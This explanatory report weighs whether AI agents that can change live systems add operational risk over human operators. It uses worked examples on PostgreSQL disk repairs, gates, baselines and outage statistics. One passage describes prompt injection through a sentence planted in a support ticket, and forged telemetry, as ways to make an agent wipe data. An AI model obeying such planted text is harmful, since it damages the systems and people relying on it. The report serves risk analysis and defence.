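# Do AI agents with operational access add risk compared with human operators, and how can it be measured?

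## What operational access, operational risk and the human-only baseline mean

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing its own steps, issuing commands and calling tools. It has operational access when it has permission to change a live system that people or businesses depend on, for example by restarting a service, editing a configuration, repairing a database or releasing new software. Engineers have long done this work by hand or with scripts. Many companies call it site reliability engineering (SRE), which means keeping live software services running and repairing them when they fail. By late 2026 Google was using such agents on its own services, and Microsoft and Amazon were offering them to customers. Whether these agents raise or lower the total risk of outages and data loss depends a good deal on what they are allowed to do and what they are compared with.

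Clearing a full disk on a live database server is an example of routine work that can go badly wrong. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, writes every change to a write-ahead log before it alters the data files, so that it can rebuild a consistent state after a crash. According to *Disk Full Failure*, a page of the official manual, a full data disk does not corrupt data but may stop useful work. If the disk that holds the log fills up, the whole server may shut down.

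One cause of a full disk is an idle replication slot, which makes the server keep old log files until a replica (a copy of the database) has read them. GitLab, a code-hosting company, instructs its engineers in its *PostgreSQL* runbook to drop the slot if they can do without that replica. If the server has already crashed, they first free some space by deleting a reserve file named DO_NOT_MOVE_THIS_FILE. The last resort is to delete old log files by hand, which GitLab calls "extremely hazardous" because the server cannot recover if it loses a file it still needs.

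People made this mistake long before agents existed. The log directory used to be called pg_xlog, and some users mistook its contents for ordinary log files and deleted them, "causing irrecoverable data loss", according to PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2017). The developers renamed the directory pg_wal to try to prevent this.

### Levels of access

How much an agent could damage that server depends on its level of access. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system for repairing cloud networks and defines five levels for it. The table below uses four of them and adds a read-only level below those four.

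| Level of access | What the agent does about the full disk | Who decides on the change | Malik's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Checks free space, the size of the log directory and the state of the replication slots, and reports the findings | No change takes place | None |
| Suggest | Names the idle slot as the likely cause and writes out the command to drop it | An engineer, who also runs the command | 0, advisory |
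| Act after approval | Prepares the command and runs it once an engineer agrees | An engineer, case by case | 1, supervised |
| Act with later review | Drops the slot at once; an engineer reads the record afterwards | The agent | 2, monitored |
| Act alone in approved categories | Drops slots that belong to retired replicas, because the company has cleared that category, and passes other cases to an engineer | The company, in advance | 3, autonomous |

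At Malik's remaining level, "self-improving", the agent may also revise its own procedures, which here would mean rewriting the runbook.

Describing an agent's autonomy in words is safer than using level numbers, because different schemes define the same number differently. In Malik's scheme, a level 2 agent acts first and is reviewed afterwards. At Google, a level 2 agent has to wait for approval, according to *AI in SRE*, a company white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey by Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), a level 2 agent cannot change anything.

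An agent that only reads or suggests can still do harm, for example if an engineer trusts a wrong suggestion and deletes the wrong file. But the main failures change once the agent can execute commands. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) expect mostly wasted time and misleading explanations at lower levels of autonomy, and unsafe changes and delayed recovery at higher ones. They present this as a design rule, not a measurement. Human approval can also be meaningless, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), a general scheme that sorts agents by the role left to the user, lists how to prevent this as an open question.

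Access is separate from skill, so a poor agent may have full access to a database that a very capable one can't touch. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines the allowed level of autonomy by how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume, which makes it a management choice. In practice, "permission" covers two settings. In the documentation for its operations agent, Microsoft distinguishes permissions, which determine what the agent can reach, from run modes, which determine whether it has to ask before acting. An agent with full permissions in review mode can still delete a log if someone carelessly approves the action. An agent in autonomous mode without permission to delete files can't delete them on its own, although Microsoft's agent will prompt for temporary access when it lacks a permission.

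An agent can also operate at different levels for different actions. Google's AI Operator, an agent that responds to alerts, repairs minor incidents alone but waits for approval on critical operations. If an action's risk score looks high, a separate control program can immediately withdraw the agent's freedom to act alone and send the request to an engineer. This check exists because the same command can be harmless on one day and destructive on another. Engineers writing for Google Cloud give the example of rolling a program back to its previous version, which is generally safe but not in every state of the system. Similarly, dropping a replication slot is harmless if the replica is gone for good but very harmful if the replica was about to reconnect.

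Most research on these systems does not involve write access. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems that use language models and found that 14 advise, six investigate without changing anything and only two can make changes, both within narrow limits. Neither of those two had a controlled comparison of outcomes in production, the live environment that customers use. Companies have gone further, though cautiously. On 25 August 2026 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began letting customers instruct its agent to act on their systems, with changes off by default, according to AWS's *What's new*. On 2 December it added instructions for running a repair plan one stage at a time, stopping it and rolling it back, according to its *Document history*. Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents, and suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before letting it handle any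 incidents alone.

### Risk, exposure and gates

Operational risk is the expected loss from outages, data loss and faulty changes in running a system, including rare severe events. The expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. If an agent destroys a database once in ten thousand repairs, that one loss may be greater than the losses from all the short outages combined, and a company that has watched only a few hundred repairs will probably not have seen it.

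Failures also have to be measured relative to exposure, which is the number of actions, changes or incidents over which they are counted. Losing two databases in fifty repairs would end any trial of an agent, but two losses in fifty thousand repairs might be fewer than the people it replaced would have caused.

Blast radius is how much of a system one action can damage. A command that deletes log files endangers one database if it runs on one server, but every database in a data centre, including replicas, if it runs on every server there. Malik's system estimates the blast radius before each repair by checking which services depend on the device, whether spare equipment can take over and what other work is in progress, and it blocks any repair above a set threshold. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that an agent's failure can reach much further, and spread much faster, than a human operator's.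 This warning is an engineering judgement about speed and scale, with no estimate of how often such failures happen, and it also applies to a script with the same reach.

A gate is a check, by a person or a program, that an action must pass before it runs. In the full-disk case, a program could compare each file with the latest checkpoint, the point from which PostgreSQL would start its recovery, and refuse to delete anything newer. That would catch the worst error in GitLab's runbook, but it could still let the agent delete an older file that the main server no longer needs and a replica that has fallen behind does. The replica then couldn't catch up unless it could fetch the file from an archive, and rebuilding a replica takes GitLab's engineers several hours.

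Bilal and colleagues argue more generally that even a gate that works perfectly guarantees only the properties its designers built into it, and that stale information or a fault in the checker can defeat it. A gate's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safeguards have acted, which in this example comes from the lagging replica.

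### Three baselines

Whether an agent adds risk depends on what it is compared with, and people who argue about agents often have different comparisons in mind.

For a company deciding whether to use an AI agent, the comparison that matters most is with its present practice, in which engineers use their usual scripts, runbooks and reviews but no AI agent. The human-only baseline is the losses that the same work would produce under that practice. Net operational risk is the risk with agents and their safeguards in place, minus this baseline.

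Another comparison is with a person who has the same permissions as the agent and nothing else. We can use it to tell whether the agent is a worse operator than a human or whether the permissions are the main hazard. The last comparison is with nobody acting until help arrives, which is realistic at three in the morning in a company without an engineer on call.

The same agent can do better in one of these comparisons and worse in another. The figures below are invented, with one lost database counted as equal to 500 hours of downtime.

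| Who handles 1,000 full disks | Hours of downtime | Databases lost | Total loss in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers with runbook, scripts and checks | 250 | 1 | 750 |
| A person with the agent's permissions and no checks | 150 | 5 | 2,650 |
| Nobody for three hours, then the usual repair | 3,250 | 1 | 3,750 |
| The agent | 50 | 2 | 1,050 |

The agent is far better than waiting or an unchecked person, but the company would lose more with it than it loses now. The result also depends on how many hours of downtime a lost database is counted as. Below 200 hours, the agent's speed would make up for the extra loss, and it would beat present practice too.

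Waiting is usually undervalued. A full disk mainly causes downtime, and PostgreSQL can normally recover once there is space again, whereas a wrong deletion may be permanent. A hasty repair therefore has little benefit if an engineer will arrive in ten minutes, but it may be worth the risk if nobody is due for eight hours.

Amazon's account of an incident in December 2025 shows how easy it is to confuse the comparisons. AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend, was briefly interrupted in one region, and the Financial Times connected the interruption with AI. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, an error that could occur with any developer tool "or manual action". Amazon was comparing AI with a person who has the same permissions, and the comparison may well be correct. According to The Decoder, Amazon had also told the newspaper that the engineer involved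 had "broader permissions than expected".

But the argument does not address whether the work was riskier than it would have been under the checks that people normally go through. Amazon's own remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, bears on that question. The company also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That is a claim about a rate, so supporting it requires data on how much work was done with and without those tools.

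Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that agents should not hold their developers' standing, human-like credentials, and should receive only the access a task requires, when it requires it. In a deployment that follows this advice, the agent has less power than the engineer. A same-permissions comparison would not represent that deployment, which is another reason not to rely on it.

The human-only baseline includes ordinary automation. In *AI in SRE*, the blog post that accompanies Google's white paper, Malesevic and Heiser state as a principle that work classic systems already automate successfully does not need an AI replacement. For the database, the PostgreSQL Wiki suggests keeping the log on a separate file system or under a quota, and monitoring its growth. A company that does this will have fewer full disks, and it should not credit an agent with repairs that a simple alarm would have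 made unnecessary.

### Coding and attacks

Operating a live system differs from writing code for it. If an agent writes a new clean-up script, the script normally goes through tests, review and a gradual release before it reaches the database, whereas a deletion the agent runs on the server takes effect at once. Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction. They exclude general coding agents and include a coding agent only if it starts from operational evidence, such as an alert, and its change is checked against an operational result.

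The line between writing code and operating a system is not completely clear. Faulty code also causes outages once somebody releases it, and an agent that releases its own code has operational access by definition. Records of production changes are therefore relevant to operational risk, but they cover more steps than operational actions alone, and a failure can come from the code, the review or the release.

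A risk assessment also needs to separate accidents from attacks. If an agent deletes the wrong log file because it misread a date, that is an accident, and evaluators can estimate how often such accidents happen given enough exposure. It is an attack if an outsider plants a sentence in a support ticket that gets the agent to empty the directory. Bilal and colleagues treat this technique, prompt injection, as a security threat, along with false telemetry, in which an attacker forges the measurements an agent relies on. Past frequency is a poor guide to the risk of attacks because an attacker looks for an input that makes the agent fail and then repeats it.

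Operational risk as defined above mainly concerns accidents. Some safeguards also work against attacks. For example, the gate that blocks the deletion of recent log files works whether the bad command came from a misread date or from a sentence an attacker planted. But a company can infer almost nothing from a low accident rate about how its agent will behave when someone is trying to mislead it.

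## How to calculate the net change in risk

Banks had to estimate this kind of risk long before AI agents existed. Their staff and computers cause many small losses and a few enormous ones, and regulators wanted each bank to hold enough capital to cover both. In *Operational Risk* (2001), the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, proposed that banks multiply their volume of business by the probability of a loss event and by the loss given such an event, then add the results across all business lines and types of loss. Regulators later removed banks' internal models from the capital rules, according to the current standard from the Bank for International Settlements. But reliability engineers, insurers and AI researchers still use versions of the same multiplication.

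For work on live systems, the formula needs a factor for gates and a term for outages that last too long:

Loss = sum over kinds of failure of (exposure × probability of a harmful action × gate miss rate × average severity) + losses from slow recovery

Net operational risk is this loss with agents minus the loss without them, so a positive result means agents add risk. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies the same kind of subtraction to tender evaluation. It compares a person working with an AI system against two people, and reports that the mixed pair made inconsistent decisions 0.2 percentage points less often over 200 synthetic cases. That difference is less than one case, so it is better evidence that the two pairs are about equally consistent than that the mixed pair is slightly more consistent.

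### The terms

Exposure here means the number of changes per month. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, also treats usage as a separate factor, because a firm that occasionally uses a bot to summarise documents has far less exposure than one running many customer-service agents. Its ideal measures of usage are the number of requests to the model or the amount of text the model processes, but these work poorly for operational access because an agent may read thousands of log lines during an investigation and change nothing.

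The probability of a harmful action can refer to a single command or a whole task, and the two are easily confused. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses h for the probability of a harmful action at each step, so the probability of at least one in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. If h is one in a thousand, that is about 2.0% for 20 steps and 3.9% for 40, so an agent that works twice as long between reviews is nearly twice as likely to do some harm. The paper describes this growth as faster than proportional, but under its formula the growth is slightly slower than proportional.

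*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) separates the failure rate from the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation. That probability corresponds closely to the gate miss rate. In the paper's invented example, a lender makes 1,000 automated decisions a month, 3% of them fail, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. If 85% of the failures take effect, the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. If reviewers catch 85% of the failures, the expected loss falls to $225,000, although the model still fails at the same rate.

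To separate the two factors, a company has to log near misses, the harmful actions that its gate stopped. It also has to measure how often the gate misses mistakes made by the company's own agent. A reviewer who catches nine in ten planted errors may do much worse when the agent has misread a confusing dashboard, because the reviewer is looking at the same dashboard. For this reason, *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that evaluations should model the joint errors of people and AI and measure how much safer the whole system becomes.

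Severity needs a common unit, and this section uses the service-hour, which is an hour's outage for every user of a service. An outage that affects a tenth of users for ten hours also counts as one service-hour. Brown's *Know thy enemy* describes how Google's reliability engineers estimate the yearly loss from a risk. They add the time to detect a fault to the time to repair it, then multiply by the number of times it happens per year and by the share of users it affects. Brown warns that such figures often rest on intuition, and recommends aiming only for the right order of magnitude.

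Converting lost data into service-hours requires judgement, and the severity of the loss depends heavily on whether the damage can be undone. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* multiplies the size of the damage by one minus its recoverability. Recoverability is the probability of detecting the damage in time multiplied by the probability of then repairing it. If these probabilities are 90% and 80%, 28% of the potential loss remains. Without a backup, the probability of repair may be close to zero, so quick detection helps little.

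The last term, losses from slow recovery, covers outages that the operator did not cause, such as hardware failures. An agent may repair these much faster than a person. Severity already includes delays in repairing the operator's own mistakes, so this term should exclude them.

### An invented month

Suppose people at a company make 1,000 changes a month under their usual checks. Of these changes, 2% cause an incident that loses 20 service-hours, and one in 50,000 destroys data and loses 2,000 service-hours. The company then hands the work to agents, which make 1,500 changes a month. Of these, 3% are faulty, but a gate catches 60% of the faulty ones. One change in 10,000 still destroys data after the gate. The calculation below does not yet include recovery.

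| | People | Agents with a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a month | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Faulty changes | 20 | 45 |
| Faulty changes that cause an incident | 20 | 18 |
| Loss from these incidents, in service-hours | 400 | 360 |
| Expected data-destroying changes | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Loss from destroyed data, in service-hours | 40 | 300 |
| Total monthly loss | 440 | 660 |
| Loss per change | 0.44 | 0.44 |

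Net operational risk is 220 service-hours a month, which means that agents increase the expected loss by half. The increase comes entirely from destroyed data, which the company would expect about once every seven months with agents and once every four years with people. Routine incidents fall from 20 to 18 a month, and the loss from them falls from 400 service-hours to 360. In about six months out of seven, no agent would destroy data, and the company's monthly report would show an improvement.

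The Basel Committee warned of the same gap in banks' loss histories. The section on measurement covers how long a company would have to watch before it could put a confidence limit on such a rare event.

### More changes, more losses

The loss per change in the table is the same for people and agents, so monthly loss rises only because agents make more changes. This will often happen in practice, because one of the main reasons to use agents is to get more done.

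Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) includes a calculator that estimates the yearly loss from downtime by multiplying the number of software releases by the share that fail, the hours needed to recover and the hourly cost of downtime. In its example, AI raises the number of releases from 50 to 56 a year and the failure rate from 5% to 6%. If each recovery takes four hours and downtime costs $100,000 an hour, the yearly loss grows by $344,000. Even at the old failure rate, the six extra releases would add $120,000. Google presents these numbers as assumptions for readers to replace with their own, and the calculation has no separate term for a rare disaster.

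He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, measured something similar at a software company whose technology chief had asked for twice the output with AI. They estimate that at the April 2026 level of AI use, developers made 1.8 times as many pull requests (proposed code changes) as they would have without AI. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, rose 1.4-fold. The share of changes that were reverts did not rise with AI use, so comparing rates would show no problem, even though the company had more reverts to deal with. These were changes to code, not commands on live systems, and He and colleagues caution that reverts miss many defects and incidents.

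Whether the agents caused the extra loss depends on what their extra changes are for, because the human-only baseline covers the same work. In this example, agents make 1,500 changes and customers suffer 660 hours of loss. If the agents need all 1,500 changes to do what people did in 1,000, the baseline is 440 hours and the agents add 220. If the other 500 changes are useful work that people would have done at their usual loss rate, the baseline is 660 hours and the agents add nothing.

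A company can partly tell these cases apart by checking whether its changes have become smaller. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and developers produced more features and bug fixes, which looks like additional work. A company in that position has to decide whether the additional work is worth the additional outages.

### Faster recovery

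Suppose that hardware failures and other outside causes also produce 20 outages a month. If engineers repair them, each outage results in 20 lost service-hours, or 400 in total. If agents restore service faster and each outage results in only 5, the total is 100. Adding these figures to the table gives 840 hours for people and 760 for agents. The agents now reduce risk by 80 hours a month, even though they still destroy data more than seven times as often as people do.

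The break-even point in this variant is 9 service-hours per outage. Similarly, the extra loss in Google's example disappears if the time to recover from a failed release drops from four hours to just under three.

Gains of this size are plausible for some faults. Malik reports that his agents for cloud networks cut resolution times from hours to minutes, but only for incidents they handled alone, and engineers still deal with unfamiliar failures. A company should therefore apply the speed-up only to the outages its agent would handle. If the agent in the example could repair only half of the 20 outages, the agents' total would be 910 hours, again higher than the total for people.

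### Staff hours

If an engineer acts as the gate and spends 10 extra minutes on each of the 1,500 changes, that adds 250 staff-hours a month, about one and a half full-time jobs. Scoping (deciding what the agent may do and setting its permissions) takes additional time.

These staff-hours belong on a separate line from lost service-hours, because an hour of an engineer's time and an hour without a working service rarely cost the same. The Basel Committee excluded spending on better controls, prevention and quality assurance from its loss figure, but included the cost of fixing a problem after it had happened. Srivastava and Sah also keep oversight separate from losses. Their lender pays $100,000 a month for oversight and avoids $1,050,000 in expected losses.

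Review can still increase operational risk, for example when reviewers get tired or rushed and let more faulty changes through. If the gate in the example caught 40% of faulty changes instead of 60%, routine incidents would account for 540 hours and the total would be 840 hours.

This risk is realistic. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review filled much of the gap, and the share of reverts did not rise, so the study does not show that less human review let more serious faults through. Still, a company can't assume that reviewers spend ten careful minutes on each change just because its policy requires it.

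Engineers can also neglect different work. If the 250 hours come out of the time for testing backups, the next person to delete a database by mistake may find that the backup doesn't restore. The company would normally attribute that loss to human error, but it belongs in the total with agents because it would not have happened without them.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides some evidence of such a spillover. In open-source projects for AI research and development, human review comments per thousand lines of code fell by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for changes without traceable AI use. The share of changes without traceable AI use that got a formal human review stayed at about 80%. Comments are only a proxy for attention, and their number could also fall because the code got cleaner or because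 automated reviewers found the obvious faults first. But if reviewers are reading human work less carefully, comparing agents' changes with people's changes in the same month would miss part of the harm.

### "Safeguards make agents safe, so access adds no risk"

This argument holds only if the safeguards stop almost every harmful action, whatever gets past them is no worse than what people already do, and the safeguards cause no losses themselves.

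Malik makes a claim like the first premise. He writes that his safety framework prevented every potentially harmful action from reaching production without appropriate verification, and he reports no critical incidents, but he doesn't say how many actions the agents took. The agents in the invented example would also have a 64% chance of going three months without destroying any data, so a clean record is weak evidence unless we know how many actions it covers. Bilal and colleagues surveyed operations agents and found that the evidence is comparatively strong for reading and diagnosis but much less complete for changing live systems, which is where the premise has to hold.

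The share of faulty changes a gate must catch depends on the human baseline. In the example, the gate would have to catch 84% of ordinary faulty changes, instead of 60%, to bring the agents' total risk down to that of human operators. Reducing data-destroying changes from one in 10,000 to one in 37,500 would have the same effect on the total without changing the routine gate, and might be a better option. Measured miss rates for real gates appear later in this report.

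The second premise is the weakest. Gates catch only the faults that somebody foresaw, so the harmful actions they miss are not a random sample. The missed actions may well be more unusual, and more severe on average, than those the gates stop. If so, a company that multiplies the miss rate by the severity of a typical fault would underestimate its residual risk.

The third premise fails whenever a gate holds up a good repair during an outage, or takes reviewers away from something important.

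A weaker version of the argument, that a constraint can remove a whole kind of failure, is probably right.

Suppose 50 of the 1,500 changes, such as deletions and alterations to database structure, account for all the data loss. The company withdraws the agents' permission to make these changes and has engineers make them instead. Data loss returns to the engineers' old rate, measured against the total number of changes. The monthly loss is then 428 hours, made up of 348 from the agents' routine incidents, 20 from the engineers' routine incidents and 60 from destroyed data. This is slightly less than the 440 hours that people caused with only 1,000 changes.

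### "An agent that needs this much constraint has no net benefit"

The opposite argument also has three premises: an agent that needs heavy constraints is a worse operator than a person, the constraints cost at least as much as the agent saves, and the agent has no other advantage.

In the example, 3% of the agents' changes are faulty before the gate, compared with 2% of people's. Such failure rates have to be measured and can't be inferred from the constraints placed on agents, because companies also constrain engineers with peer review, limited permissions and gradual releases.

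The second premise is a matter of arithmetic. If an engineer needs 30 minutes to make a change, 1,000 changes a month take 500 staff-hours. Reviewing the same changes made by agents takes 250, so the company saves 250 hours, minus the time spent on scoping and maintenance. If engineers needed only 15 minutes per change, review would take all the time the agents saved, though the company would still get 500 more changes.

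The cost of review also depends on which actions are reviewed. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes triggering human review only when the expected loss justifies its cost. In the example, the gate takes 250 staff-hours and prevents 27 incidents, saving 540 service-hours, which is worthwhile for almost any service that customers depend on. But a ten-minute review of a restart with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a one-hour outage would save at most 0.001 service-hours on average. That review would be worthwhile only if preventing an hour's outage were worth more than 167 hours of an engineer's time.

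Averages alone are not enough to judge risk, though. Bilal and colleagues separate actions that have a well-tested way of being undone from those with lasting side effects, and propose that a good overall score should never make up for failing a mandatory check. This approach suits the example because a small group of irreversible changes causes nearly half of the agents' total loss.

The third premise leaves out recovery. An agent that may only restart services and roll back recent releases is heavily constrained, but if it does this within minutes of a failure at three in the morning, it could prevent more loss than it causes.

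### Would the same safeguards have helped people?

The comparison so far is between agents with a new gate and people without one. A company can't tell from this how much of the result is due to the agents, and the comparison leaves out the option of building the gate and keeping the people.

| Monthly loss in service-hours | Without the new gate | With the new gate |
|---|---|---|
| People, 1,000 changes | 440 | 200 |
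| Agents, 1,500 changes | at least 1,200 | 660 |

The figure of 200 assumes that the gate also catches 60% of people's faulty changes and none of the data-destroying ones. Running the gate would take about 167 staff-hours. With the same gate, people lose 0.20 service-hours per change and agents lose 0.44, so the loss per change was equal in the earlier table because only the agents had the gate.

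Real outages suggest that this objection is serious. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a caching configuration change that disabled YouTube for 13 minutes. The engineers had been fairly sure it was harmless. A canary release, which applies a change to a small part of the system first, could have contained the outage before it became global. It would have worked the same way if an agent had written the configuration.

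Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release reactivated old code. Srivastava and Sah estimate that quicker ways to stop trading, along with human approval of unusual orders, would have cut the expected loss to $74 million, and better testing and gradual release to $45 million. These estimates are shaky because they rest on a 98% probability of failure per release, which Srivastava and Sah derive from the size of this single loss. One disaster can't show how often releases fail. But the controls are ordinary and would have been useful without any AI agent.

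The objection has limits. People's 2% failure rate already reflects their existing reviews. Those reviews have probably removed many of the easy faults, so a new gate might catch a smaller share of the rest. Even if it caught only a fifth, the people's total would be 360 hours, still well below the agents' 660. Engineers may also skip a gate when they are in a hurry, whereas a company can deny an agent the permissions it would need to skip one.

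Some safeguards matter more for agents than for people. A limit on how many servers one operator can change per minute makes little difference to someone typing commands by hand, but it could prevent most of the damage from an agent that repeats a mistake across a data centre. A company therefore has to estimate each safeguard's effect on both kinds of operator. Any check that agents' changes must pass should probably also apply to the changes people still make.

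## How often human operators cause failures

In the invented month above, 2% of people's changes caused an incident and one in 50,000 destroyed data. There is plenty of real data on human failure, but most of it describes outages without recording how much work people did, so it can't replace either of these assumed rates.

### Outage surveys

The Uptime Institute certifies data centres and surveys the companies that run them. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) draws on two of its surveys, one from spring 2025 and one from February and March 2026.

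| What operators reported | Share | Respondents | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impactful outage in the past three years | 50% | 754 | Global Data Center Survey 2025 |
| A cost above $100,000 for their latest major outage | 57% | 94 | Global Data Center Survey 2025 |
| Human error as at least a minor contributor to significant outages | 92% | 220 | Data Center Resiliency Survey 2026 |
| Staff failing to follow procedures, as one of the most common forms of human error behind outages | 59% | 199 | Data Center Resiliency Survey 2026 |

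The 2025 survey mostly covers failures of data centres themselves, while the 2026 survey covers outages of any IT service, so multiplying their percentages together makes no sense.

The 92% is a share of operators, though Donnellan and colleagues sometimes describe it as a share of outages. Uptime asked operators how far human error had contributed to any significant, serious or severe outages over three years. An operator with six outages could answer "minor contributor" because of one of them. The answers split almost evenly between minor, moderate and major contributor.

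Uptime treats human error as a contributing factor, not a root cause. An outage after a bad update could come from a software defect, a wrong setting or a skipped test. If a generator fails to start because of a maintenance mistake, operators usually report a power problem. People design, install and maintain everything in a data centre, so an investigator who looks far enough back will nearly always find a human mistake. Finding one doesn't show whether a different operator would have prevented the outage.

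Much of this work is also physical. In the 2025 survey, power was the primary cause of 45% of the latest impactful outages. In late 2025, a procedural error during cooling system maintenance led to an 11-hour outage that disrupted trading at CME, a large financial exchange. An AI agent with operational access doesn't service cooling systems, so the figures closest to its work are those for configuration and change management. Among operators with major network outages, 41% named this as a common cause, as did 51% of those with major software or IT system outages.

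Calculating a baseline rate of human-error outages requires knowing how many changes operators made, which even a perfect count of those outages doesn't include. If human error caused nine out of ten outages, those nine could have come from 1,000 changes or from 100,000. Human error's share of outages can also rise without anyone making more mistakes, for example because better generators have eliminated power failures. The 59% figure similarly leaves out the times staff ignored a procedure and nothing happened.

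The cost figure is more useful because the calculation needs a severity term. Of the 94 operators, 43% put the cost below $100,000, 37% between $100,000 and $1 million, and 20% above $1 million. These estimates include lost opportunities and damage to reputation, and cover only outages that operators considered impactful, so they would greatly overstate the cost of an ordinary faulty change.

### Causes in large cloud services

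Engineers' incident reports give a more detailed picture of causes. Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fight Production Incidents?*, studied severe incidents at Microsoft Teams, the video-meeting and chat service. Satarin (2023), in a talk also titled *How to Fight Production Incidents?*, gives the full distribution for the 152 incidents:

| Root cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
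| Code bug | 27.0% |
| Failure of a service that Teams depends on | 16.4% |
| Infrastructure | 15.8% |
| Deployment error | 13.2% |
| Configuration bug | 12.5% |
| Database or network | 10.5% |
| Authentication failure | 4.6% |

Deployment errors and configuration bugs are the categories closest to what an operator does, and together they account for about a quarter of the incidents. The true share may be higher, because an operator's change can be counted under a category that sounds like a technical fault. For example, Satarin applies the same categories to a Microsoft outage in January 2023 and puts it under "database or network", although engineers ended it by rolling back a network change.

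These results are dated and come from a single service. Ghosh and colleagues also excluded about 35% of incidents because they lacked a complete postmortem (a written analysis of what went wrong). The study is still relevant to the human baseline for recovery. In 30% of the incidents, repair was slow even after engineers knew the cause, because of poor documentation, weak procedures or manual steps. Nearly 80% of incidents ended without a fix to code or configuration, most often through a rollback or a change to infrastructure such as adding capacity.

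Dogga, Bansal and colleagues, in *AutoARTS*, examined 2,051 high-impact incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud and recorded every contributing factor, an average of 3.6 per incident. Human error or a flawed or missing process contributed to 18% of incidents. Most of the gap between this figure and Uptime's 92% probably comes from definitions. Dogga and colleagues counted mistakes in writing code, configurations and troubleshooting guides separately, and these contributed to 50% of incidents. A definition of human error that included them would have given a much higher figure.

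The 18% matter disproportionately because they took 123 hours to mitigate on average, compared with 27 hours for incidents involving deployment problems. Dogga and colleagues give the accidental deletion of a database as an example. A few very long incidents may account for much of the 123-hour average.

Companies that repeat this exercise with their own records should expect some of the recorded causes to be wrong. Dogga and colleagues checked 1,241 reports by hand and found that engineers had chosen the wrong cause in 29% of them.

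### Failures per change

The best real-world rate comes from *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a report by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom. For the report, 23 firms supplied data on more than a million changes to live systems in 2019, and 1.6% of these changes resulted in an incident. In a pilot with four other sets of records from 2018, covering over 100,000 changes, the rate was 1.1%.

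Only 14% of these incidents affected customers, or about one in every 450 changes. The FCA's definition of an incident includes a failed component that has not yet disrupted any service. The invented month's 2% incident rate is therefore a little high but realistic, but its assumption of 20 lost service-hours per incident would be far too pessimistic for firms like these.

The 1.6% figure is imprecise because the FCA gives the number of incidents as 13,767 in one place and nearly 20,000 in another. For a million changes, that would mean a rate between 1.4% and 2%. Rates also differed significantly between firms. They were lower at firms that made smaller, more frequent releases and higher at firms with a lot of outdated technology. These are correlations, though, and well-run firms may do several things right at once.

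The incident rate also varies by kind of change. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time, even though they got more scrutiny. Change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some firms' boards rejected none all year. This led the FCA to doubt that the boards work as a check, but engineers may also prepare more carefully when they know a board will review their plan. The 3.8% rate describes people working under their usual checks, which is what a baseline for present practice should measure.

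Emergency changes are especially relevant to agents because many are repairs to systems that have already failed. The FCA found that 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, slightly below the rate for all changes. This is surprising because the work is hurried and the checks are shortened. The FCA suggests that staff may be more careful in emergencies, or that they may not record a new fault separately when an incident is already open. If the second explanation is right, the true rate is higher, and comparing an agent's fully logged repairs with engineers' incomplete records would be biased against the agent.

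The FCA's data are especially useful for this question because they cover 2019, before language-model agents could operate live systems, but they don't show how often a change destroyed data. Changes caused 24% of the incidents that firms rated as high severity but only 7.4% of those that affected customers, so failed changes seem to be overrepresented among the worst incidents.

Software companies more often use the change failure rate, which is the share of deployments that fail. It comes from DORA, a research programme now at Google that surveys software teams every year. RedMonk's *DORA 2025* (2025) explains that many companies treated DORA's "elite" and "low" tiers as fixed benchmarks, although the researchers derived new tiers each year from the groups that appeared in the answers. In 2025 they dropped the tiers. The rate is also self-reported and covers only deployments, so it excludes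 restarts and hand-typed database repairs. Since 90% of respondents in 2025 used AI at work, newer results no longer describe people working without it.

### Error probabilities from nuclear power

Where there are no records, engineers can try to estimate the probability of human error from the nature of the task. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US nuclear regulator (Kelly and Boring, 2009), traces this approach to studies of aircraft weapons systems in the 1950s. An analyst identifies where a person could go wrong, adds those errors to a model of the whole system, and gives each error a probability.

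The classic method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The analyst breaks a job into steps, looks up each step's error probability in a table, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress. The analyst also considers whether one error makes the next more likely and whether somebody would notice an error in time.

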